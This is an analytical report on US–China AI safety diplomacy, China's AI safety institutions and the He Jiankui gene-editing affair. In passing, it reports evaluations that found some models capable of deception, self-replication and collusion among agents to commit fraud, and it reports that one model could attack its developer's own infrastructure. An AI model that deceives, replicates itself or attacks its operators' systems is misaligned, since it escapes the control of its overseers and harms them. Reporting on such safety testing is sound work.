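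Better models probably explain much of the shift in focus towards attackers. By April 2026, the signatories could write that frontier systems were able to find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Criminals and terrorists are also an easier subject for scientists from rival powers, because neither government has to admit to being the problem. In Shanghai that July, Graylin's impression was that proposals about misuse had better prospects than those about loss of control, which suggests that the group chose its subject well if it wanted officials to listen. But the London signatories didn't ask governments to limit their own use of AI for hacking, though each government has reason to worry about the other's.

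### Other private channels

Several other dialogues publish less than IDAIS, so an outsider can seldom tell what they proposed or who heard it. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The Tsinghua centre also meets European experts in a series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. These groups include people who, unlike most computer scientists, know how ministries and armed forces work. Brookings has also held public discussions. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered one in October 2026 on practical steps for AI dialogue.

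The dialogues and the International AI Safety Report share some participants. Fu Ying, who has long been associated with the Tsinghua centre, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Bengio chairs the report, and its 2026 edition lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a contributor. When the report and a dialogue reach similar conclusions, those conclusions are therefore not fully independent. The report's main use in diplomacy is probably to give officials in Beijing and elsewhere a summary of the evidence that Chinese scientists helped to review, so a Chinese negotiator can't easily dismiss it as American.

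Senator Bernie Sanders took a more public approach with his April 2026 panel, where Zeng Yi and Xue Lan appeared alongside American scholars. Critics could object that such an event lends a senator's prestige to people who hold positions in the Chinese system, and who can speak freely about superintelligence but not about their own government's use of AI. Supporters could reply that Americans often justify racing ahead on AI by claiming that nobody in China worries about safety, and that hearing from Chinese scholars is an easy way to test that claim. A panel can change what an American audience believes about China, but it isn't suited to negotiation.

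### Official talks, 2023 to 2026

The first official talks resulted from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in California in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The two governments sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement.

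In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and included no way to verify it. Biden left office two months later, and the two governments held no further AI talks until 2026, although the scientists met in Shanghai in the meantime.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived discussion of AI talks between the US and China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July, former American officials were arguing that talks would serve American interests by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument doesn't require trusting China, which may be why it suits Washington.

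The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described it in standard diplomatic terms as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Trade officials now lead the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken for the American side, and the commerce ministry has briefed on the Chinese side. A dispute over tariffs or chips could therefore stop the discussion of safety.

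A few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but their announcements differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and "in November". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept "AI". A foreign scientist who reads only the American text could easily think that the channel is for future systems.

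The channel is still little more than an intention. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

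Chinese negotiators seem to know what the dialogues still lack. Someone involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, that China and the US planned to work on specific problems in November because time was short. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests what the two sides could settle. It says they need shared definitions of a major risk and of serious loss of control, as well as rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. Without a reporting system, the article argues, nobody can build up the cases needed to understand how the risks are changing.

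### The November round

It isn't clear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. In September, Bessent said officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and incident reporting, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November, he said the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent travelled with Trump.

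There appears to be no published participant list or joint text from a separate AI session. Five days after the summit, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

On 20 November, Bessent described a commitment to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. It is the only reported commitment on AI that can be traced to a named official. It extends the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, but so far only one side has described it. The leaders disagreed about broader rules. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects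 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say new American restrictions on AI chips further strained the relationship.

### Did private dialogues lead to official steps?

Private dialogues now happen every year, so any official step will follow one of them, whether or not the dialogue influenced it. The London scientists met less than a month before Trump went to Beijing, for example, but governments usually prepare a summit over several months. Better evidence of influence would be ideas in official agreements that are hard to explain without the dialogues.

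China and the United States haven't adopted the most distinctive proposals from IDAIS, such as making access to their markets depend on safety audits, creating an international body that can enforce red lines, and agreeing to require safety cases. They have adopted much more general ideas that diplomats would probably think of unaided, such as talking regularly, warning each other of accidents and keeping humans in charge.

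The incident channel is the best evidence that the dialogues influenced the two governments. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting and shared contingency plans two years before the governments agreed to set up the channel. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. People who advise both governments had therefore already worked on nearly the same problem.

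However, officials considering AI accidents could have started from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The Hugging Face attack, only two months before the agreement, also gave both governments a concrete reason to want a warning. Bessent named runaway AI agents among the main risks when he described the talks in September, according to Sing Tao Daily, and Yuyuan Tantian wrote about models that "escape". Both descriptions fit the attack at least as well as the Venice statement. The governments also adopted only a small part of what the scientists had asked for, since the Venice statement envisaged many countries registering models and agreeing on tripwires in advance.

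IDAIS is an unlikely source of the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons. The Beijing statement describes how scientists and governments helped to avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, but none of the three statements signed before Lima calls for human control of nuclear launches. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a more plausible influence because it had been discussing military AI for five years. But the American government had adopted human control of launches for its own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 one of its arms control officials publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so Chinese officials didn't need a private dialogue to learn what the United States wanted. Private experts might still have helped to convince them that the request was sincere, but that would be very hard to prove from outside.

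Xi's own words are another way to test the claim. In his July 2026 speech, quoted by MIRI, he called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This resembles the Venice proposals, and several Chinese signatories of the Venice statement advise the state. Xi had already used nearly the same formula at a Politburo study session in April 2025. But the expert who briefed that session, former university president Zheng Nanning, hasn't signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Three months after the briefing, Zheng told the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. The Chinese leadership thus had a domestic source for this worry, though Zheng may himself have read the foreign research.

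The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's own statement (2026) also overlaps with the London statement. It warned that frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and called on leading companies to build guardrails into their models. Three months earlier, the London signatories had listed hospitals, water, electricity, financial markets and air traffic control. Both groups were probably reacting to the same models, whose hacking abilities had become hard to ignore.

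Chinese policy may sometimes have influenced the dialogue, rather than the reverse. In London, the scientists asked developers of open-weight models to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. TC260 had recommended this seven months earlier. Western researchers had also been studying the technique, so it isn't clear that either side learned it from the other.

The clearest sign of IDAIS's influence is a framework for managing severe risks that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It uses red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication, deception and cyberattacks. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, which also combined red lines with early-warning thresholds. They went further than signing a declaration by testing 18 models against the framework. Western companies had already published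 similar frameworks, so the laboratory could have borrowed the structure from them. Zhou Bowen had also proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, before Venice but after the Beijing meeting. The dialogues still seem likely to have helped, because the people, vocabulary and timing are all consistent with that.

The dialogues have given foreign scientists access to senior Chinese officials. Around the Shanghai conference in 2025, Hinton, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control, his main theme in public, but the official summaries don't record which risks they discussed. Such access is valuable only if someone follows it up, and nobody outside the Chinese government can tell whether anyone did.

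Summit politics best explains when governments act. The scientists kept meeting through the gap after Lima but did not get official talks restarted, and talks resumed once Trump and Xi wanted a better relationship. Private dialogues may matter more after governments decide to act, when officials have little time and need proposals that are already worked out. Yuyuan Tantian's reporter consulted core participants in US–China Track 2 dialogues while writing about the November agenda, so people close to the Chinese state evidently think they are worth consulting. The rules for the incident channel will test the dialogues' influence better than anything so far. If the governments publish a definition of a reportable incident that matches one a private group drafted first, the case for influence will be much stronger.

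## How much did outsiders shape China's AI safety institutions?

Foreign influence is easier to assess in institutions than in dialogues, because institutions have members, tasks and sometimes budgets that outsiders can examine. The main case is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which eight Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. Foreign governments gave its founders a model to imitate and an international group to join. Chinese experts with good political connections made the case for it at home, but the resulting body was much weaker than its British and American counterparts. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests, published in July 2025, borrowed more from abroad, but mostly from publicly available work.

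### How CnAISDA formed

Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, begin their account with a small group of Chinese scientists already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. The concern first reached policy in 2021, when an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and business figures signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Singer and colleagues think that signing alongside prominent foreigners made the subject more legitimate in China, though it still came second to economic growth.

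In November 2023, the British government invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park despite fierce opposition. A vice minister attended with a group of academics, and China signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Chinese experts who wanted a similar institute now had an example to show their government.

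The clearest recorded case of foreign prompting came in June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. Several Chinese panellists, responding to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk, said they liked the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly appealed for one, and the Party plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. Party documents of that importance take months to draft, so the panel probably had no effect on the plenum.

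Several Chinese groups then competed to become the national institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China. In September, Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing body, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is what CnAISDA's Chinese name means.

Other countries' institutes had meanwhile formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that the network had ten members at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and that individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. Observers could only guess why China wasn't a member. Its bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have preferred like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an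 institute and then not being invited to join.

The Chinese government backed a coalition instead of choosing a winner. The coalition's members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The rival Beijing and Shanghai bodies were not listed, but Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was.

Singer and colleagues name four people as especially important. Yao had scientific prestige and a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue advises the State Council. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented the association in Paris and in a newspaper article. Zeng had spent years raising AI risks at the UN. All four knew foreign experts well, but their influence in Beijing came from their careers in China.

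### Powers and record

CnAISDA has no known power to inspect a model or delay its release. In 2025, it did not appear to have its own staff or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development" while its Chinese name reverses the order. This suggests that it was meant to address foreigners more than to restrain Chinese developers.

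The Chinese state supports CnAISDA. At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, said that its member institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. CnAISDA organised the conference's first plenary devoted to safety and used it to reissue voluntary company commitments.

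The commitments adapted a foreign idea. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the first version in December 2024, seven months after developers from several countries made similar promises in Seoul. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies when it encouraged the companies to share their methods for assessing risk. The Chinese text matches the Seoul one on transparency and safety research but puts less emphasis on the level of risk at which a developer must act, which is the part most likely to burden a company. The 2025 revision added a promise to take part in international dialogue. Five more companies signed up, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

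Chinese companies' practice has changed less than their promises suggest. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match results to only 31 of the models, and nine had a result by the day of release. The count is a little unfair, since it includes models from before the commitments and companies may have run tests privately. Still, the companies promised transparency and have provided very little.

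CnAISDA still mainly hosts meetings. In July 2026, it held a closed-door evening session in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao presented his team's work on automated safety testing, and the group discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards. CnAISDA's member institutions do the testing itself, and they did such work before the association existed.

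### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy green-zone models as usual, must add safeguards to yellow-zone models and control access to them, and must suspend development or deployment of red-zone models. Evaluators choose a model's zone by considering where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do.

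Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this approach to 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. The team could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. It also found that newer models had lower safety scores on hacking, persuasion and collusion, in which several AI agents work together to commit fraud.

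Foreign and Chinese elements are easy to separate in this work:

| Element | Origin |
|---|---|
| A published policy that sets out what a developer will do as a model becomes more dangerous | Western. The American evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023. |
| Inspect, software suited to testing models that use tools over many steps | The British government's institute |
| OpenCompass, the main platform for testing general abilities | Chinese |
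| The "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve in step with capability | Chinese. Zhou Bowen presented it in 2024. |
| Tests for hacking, deception, self-replication and biological misuse | Similar to British and American tests |
| Yellow and red lines | Mixed. Western policies already used thresholds, and Zhou proposed the colours in 2024. |

The first row is based on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which dates the first such policy to September 2023 and lists twelve developers that have published one, none of them Chinese. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the Shanghai results as a sign that Chinese and Western risk testing were converging. The laboratory's use of Inspect is weak evidence that foreigners persuaded anyone, because Inspect is free and open-source and the laboratory could have used it without speaking to the British institute.

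Shanghai AI Lab has since developed the work in its own direction. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses harder hacking scenarios and studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. It also tests ways to reduce the risks it measures. In Beijing, Zeng's institute built a separate set of tests for frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists only authors at Chinese institutions.

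### Concordia AI as go-between

How much of the Shanghai framework counts as foreign depends partly on how one classifies Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing but has unusually close ties abroad. Its founder, Brian Tse, is affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a speaker's profile from a Singapore conference. A colleague, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first International AI Safety Report. People like these are better able than foreign visitors to see which parts of a Western safety policy would make sense to a Chinese laboratory and to help write a version that the laboratory is willing to publish.

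Concordia's latest project suggests that useful ideas could also flow out of China. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues worked with the developer Z.ai to adapt the Shanghai framework for open-weight models, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Many safeguards depend on the developer being able to monitor users or withdraw a model. They went through the framework stage by stage, marked where developers of open models can't do this, and proposed substitutes. For example, they proposed that the developer of an open model act at a lower level of dangerous capability, because it can't rely on later controls to reduce some of the risk.

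Foreigners played a minor role. Concordia discussed the subject at a workshop in Paris and at another in Shanghai that it hosted with FAR.AI, an American non-profit. Stephen Casper, a researcher at Harvard, gave comments. The drafters still left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, a conclusion many Western researchers would dispute. A critic could reply that a company can switch off a misbehaving model on its own servers but not the copies on everyone else's.

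The same pattern appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the project with two Chinese researchers, and experts from the British Standards Institution and the French non-profit SaferAI contributed. The listed writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference. The group judged crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing problems and treated catastrophic risks as poorly understood, so foreign involvement in a report doesn't necessarily mean it reflects foreign priorities.

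### Other explanations

Chinese institutions can come to resemble Western ones without any foreigner persuading anyone, for example through papers and translations. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues published an article on the risks of artificial general intelligence that drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and on well-known Western papers. If reading explains most of the change, Chinese scientists with few foreign contacts should take up an idea about as quickly as those who attend the dialogues, whereas attendees should take it up first if personal persuasion matters more. Some cases combine the two. Concordia AI found that experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a state laboratory, quoted Geoffrey Hinton and IDAIS's Venice statement when they analysed the government's safety framework. The Venice statement came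 out of a dialogue, but the experts could use it without attending.

The party-state also wants control over AI for its own reasons. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, and in February 2025 the government's new national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the internet regulator's website that the government's framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Of these three aims, only human survival sounds like a concern from the foreign debate.

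CnAISDA has no power over companies and mostly talks to foreigners, which suggests that control wasn't the main motive for creating it. An institution created mainly for control would have that power and would concentrate on what worries officials at home. Chinese AI regulation fits that description. So does the state-led safety benchmark, which *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

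National prestige explains CnAISDA better. It appeared just before a summit, with an English website and the stated purpose of representing China abroad, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. A government interested only in prestige would spend nothing on work that foreigners never see, which fits the association's lack of a budget. Such a government would also lose interest once safety institutes went out of fashion, but the association kept working after the Trump administration turned away from AI safety in 2025. This suggests either some real concern or a wish to fill the space the Americans had left. A budget for testing Chinese models at home, with results sent to regulators, would be good evidence of concern.

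Foreign governments also influenced China through prestige. By creating AI safety institutes, Britain and the United States gave Chinese leaders a reason to want a seat among those institutes, whatever the leaders believed about the risks of AI.

DeepSeek is a weaker explanation for CnAISDA's creation because the dates don't fit. The company released its R1 model in January 2025, weeks before the Paris launch, but Zeng had shown the association's name four months earlier. R1 may have affected what happened next in two opposite ways. It made Chinese leaders keener on rapid growth, and DeepSeek's chief executive soon met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. It also meant that a dangerous system could come from a Chinese laboratory, which gave China a reason to care about safety that didn't depend on foreign arguments. If Chinese companies and officials act after Chinese models do something alarming,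 that would suggest they are responding to this risk rather than to foreign persuasion.

There is now one good example of a Chinese developer acting on a danger that no foreigner had to explain. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax found in testing that its M4 model could attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences, left some abilities out of the public version and offered them only to approved research institutions in China. DeepSeek published a policy on "systemic risk" at about the same time. The European Union's AI Act uses that term for the dangers of the most capable models, so a wish to sell in Europe may also have played a part.

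China would probably have regulated AI without any foreign example, but it would not have founded CnAISDA in this form without foreign influence, most of which came from governments. Private engagement may have mattered more for who leads the work. A state that wants to be heard abroad needs representatives whom foreigners already respect, and years of joint statements had made Yao, Xue and Zeng the obvious choices. They are also among the Chinese experts most worried about catastrophe. The circle remains small, so counting institutions may overestimate how many separate people foreign contacts have reached. For example, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on research priorities, lists Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou and Tse on its steering committee beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Casper and Mindermann 2026). Drafts of the 2024 proposals, or testimony from the officials who approved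 them, would be better evidence of outside influence than another list of shared names.

### Could foreign sponsorship backfire?

Some Western supporters of AI safety fear that too much visible help would do harm. If an American foundation gave millions of dollars to Chinese university groups and think tanks that warn about AI, Chinese security officials might see it as an attempt to slow down a technology their leaders consider vital. They could then restrict all work on AI safety, including that of Chinese scientists who had reached the same views on their own.

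AI safety is especially open to this suspicion because its most cautious proposals would also preserve the American lead. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because developers who are short of it are more likely to cut corners on testing.

The usual advice is that Chinese experts should lead and foreigners should stay in the background. CnAISDA is the best evidence for this approach. Its public champion was Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat. In her article on the launch, she disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was hard to dismiss as a foreign mouthpiece. Singer and colleagues advise foreigners to worry less about formal structures and more about helping shared technical concerns become part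 of Chinese policy. Published experiments suit this well because a Chinese laboratory can repeat them and claim the result as its own.

But quiet work isn't necessarily locally led. If officials discovered that foreigners had secretly funded an apparently Chinese initiative, they would have much more reason to be suspicious than if the grant had been public. The reply is therefore strongest for work that Chinese people actually direct, with any foreign support disclosed.

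The worst version of the backlash hasn't happened. Chinese organisations still publish the names of foreign co-leads and hold workshops with American non-profits. This is only mildly reassuring, because public cooperation is less provocative than large foreign grants, which China's law on foreign non-profits already limits.

Little is known about foreign funding of China's AI safety institutions. Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise but doesn't say in that description who funds it. The best-documented Western funding involves other institutions. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) says that researchers at universities including MIT, Stanford and Oxford worked with two state-backed laboratories tied to Chinese surveillance, and that the resulting papers repeatedly acknowledged American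 and British government funding. Neither laboratory is Shanghai AI Laboratory, though one has a similar name. The findings are a reason to check a partner carefully, but they don't show that Western money built China's safety institutions.

Some Americans, in turn, suspect China of manipulating the American debate about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, attacks Senator Bernie Sanders for featuring Xue and Zeng and connects this to what it describes as covert Chinese efforts to stir up opposition to data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, describes a foreign "campaign against American AI" that includes Chinese state media and donors with foreign ties. China may well be running such campaigns, but that wouldn't make Zeng's warnings insincere, since he has also given them to Chinese audiences and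 has built tests for the dangers he describes. Still, a Chinese scientist who calls for caution can look like a foreign agent to people in both Beijing and Washington.

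## What did the gene-edited babies reveal about norms in genetics?

Genetics, unlike the AI dialogues so far, has a case that shows what foreign scientists did when a Chinese colleague privately told them about a plan to break a shared rule. In November 2018, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA his team had edited when they were embryos. Three years earlier, an international summit had called such experiments irresponsible. Several prominent American scientists had told him not to do it, but none of them stopped him. China has since made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and some American companies now hope to create edited babies themselves.

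### What the summits agreed

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. Editing a patient's other cells affects only that patient. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made both much easier after 2012. In April 2015, Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first report of using CRISPR on human embryos. Top Western journals had rejected the paper on ethical and scientific grounds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018). Huang used embryos that couldn't develop into babies, but other scientists could see that the work might lead to gene-edited babies.

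That December, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the British Royal Society and two American academies held a summit in Washington. More than 200 representatives of 22 countries came, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *World Scientists Agree to Take Cautious Step toward Human Gene Editing* (2015). The organisers' closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing*, concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. It called for this question to be "revisited on a regular basis". It also accepted that each country regulates its own scientists, but urged countries to work towards common norms because all nations share the human genome.

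Chinese scientists therefore helped to write this norm. It was to wait until certain conditions had been met, but the summit appointed nobody to decide when they had been. In early 2017, a committee of the American academies wrote that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. Its members included Pei Duanqing, who directed a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Guangzhou.

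### What He Jiankui tried to do

He Jiankui wanted to disable a gene called CCR5 in embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The gene codes for a protein on the surface of immune cells that HIV usually needs in order to enter them. Some people naturally lack 32 DNA letters in this gene, and those who inherit the deletion from both parents are highly resistant to most strains of the virus. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV that was controlled with drugs.

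The medical case was weak because the embryos weren't in danger of HIV infection. IVF clinics can wash the virus from a man's sperm, and He Jiankui's team did so. The edit could protect the children only from infection later in life, which people can avoid in simpler ways, and some strains of HIV can enter cells without using CCR5. For this small benefit, the children faced the risk that CRISPR would cut their DNA in the wrong place or change only some of their cells. They could also pass any damage on to their own children.

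The results were poor even by the experiment's own standard. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene, but the other kept a working copy, so she would not be protected, as He Jiankui acknowledged. Neither had the natural 32-letter deletion. CRISPR only cuts the DNA. The embryos' cells had repaired the cuts with different small insertions and deletions, whose effects on HIV nobody had tested. Another woman in the trial later gave birth to a third edited child. Little reliable information about the children's health is public.

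### Who knew, and what they did

The fullest account is *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for the journal *Science*. He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening. Most of the Americans below knew He Jiankui from his studies in the United States or through Direct Genomics, the DNA-sequencing company he founded in Shenzhen.

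| Person | Connection | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, Rice University | Doctoral adviser | Attended a meeting in June 2017 at which the first couples discussed consent | Told the Associated Press that volunteers could understand the risks; his lawyers later said he had not met anyone whose embryos were edited |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford University | Supervised his postdoctoral work | The plan early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged him to get proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
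| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, a Nobel laureate | Adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy | Objected in writing and asked not to be kept informed |
| Bill Efcavitch, biotechnology executive | Adviser to Direct Genomics | The plan early on, and the pregnancy | Asked why he would take such a risk with his career |
| Steve Lombardi, consultant | Helped Direct Genomics seek investors | The ambition to edit embryos, in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics, and approached investors for a related company |
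| Matthew Porteus, Stanford University | Fellow participant at a 2017 meeting | In January 2018, that he had ethics approval for a trial | Argued against it for at least half an hour and assumed he had succeeded |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford University | Bioethicist who befriended him | That he wanted to do the experiment | Tried repeatedly to slow him down |

Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, learned of the births only days before the public did. In January 2017, she and Hurlbut had invited He Jiankui to a small meeting on the ethics of gene editing. At the meeting, he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval to do it.

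Outsiders could hardly have hoped for a better personal channel to He Jiankui, who had trained in America, sought these people's advice and told some of them a great deal. Porteus remembers him sitting silently with a flushed face, so the criticism evidently hurt, but it didn't change what he did. By January 2018, he had already transferred one edited embryo, which didn't lead to a pregnancy, and neither Porteus nor Hurlbut realised the trial was under way. The twins were born that October, so their mother probably became pregnant within weeks of Porteus's lecture. A warning to Chinese regulators at that point might still have prevented the births.

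Nobody is known to have given one. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, writes that scientists who had felt uneasy defended their silence partly by saying they were unsure what He Jiankui intended. Hurlbut hoped that his relationship with He Jiankui might "preempt foolish behavior". That hope is reasonable, but it also gives a friend a reason to keep the secret, since reporting it would end the relationship and the influence. He Jiankui could also use his contacts' reputations. After one serious conversation with Hurlbut, he named him on an acknowledgements slide at a leading CRISPR conference.

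A scientist who wanted to report the plan would also have struggled to know whom to tell. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues proposed an international channel for such reports in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (2020), and a World Health Organization committee recommended something similar the following year. Such a channel would have helped Porteus more than another meeting with He Jiankui.

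Later inquiries left many questions unanswered. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut but released no details, although the president of He Jiankui's university had accused Quake of giving instructions for the experiment. Rice was still investigating Deem in August 2019 and appears never to have published its findings. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged documents and evaded supervision. They published no evidence, and the state news agency's report of their findings didn't name them.

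### Reaction in China

More than 100 Chinese scientists signed an online letter that called the experiment "crazy". Three days after the news broke, the government ordered the team to stop work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). The hospital named in the ethics approval said its committee had never met on the matter and that someone had probably forged the signatures.

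Chinese bioethicists condemned He Jiankui, but they also criticized the country's research system. In May 2019, *Reboot ethics governance in China*, a *Nature* commentary by Lei, Zhai, Qiu and Wei Zhu, described a period of soul-searching among scientists and regulators. The four called for an overhaul of how China regulates, monitors and registers biomedical experiments, and for "severe" penalties, as Cohen reported in *Chinese bioethicists call for ‘reboot’ of biomedical regulation* (2019). They also blamed a scientific culture of *jigong jinli* (急功近利), the pursuit of quick success and short-term gain, according to Scientific American.

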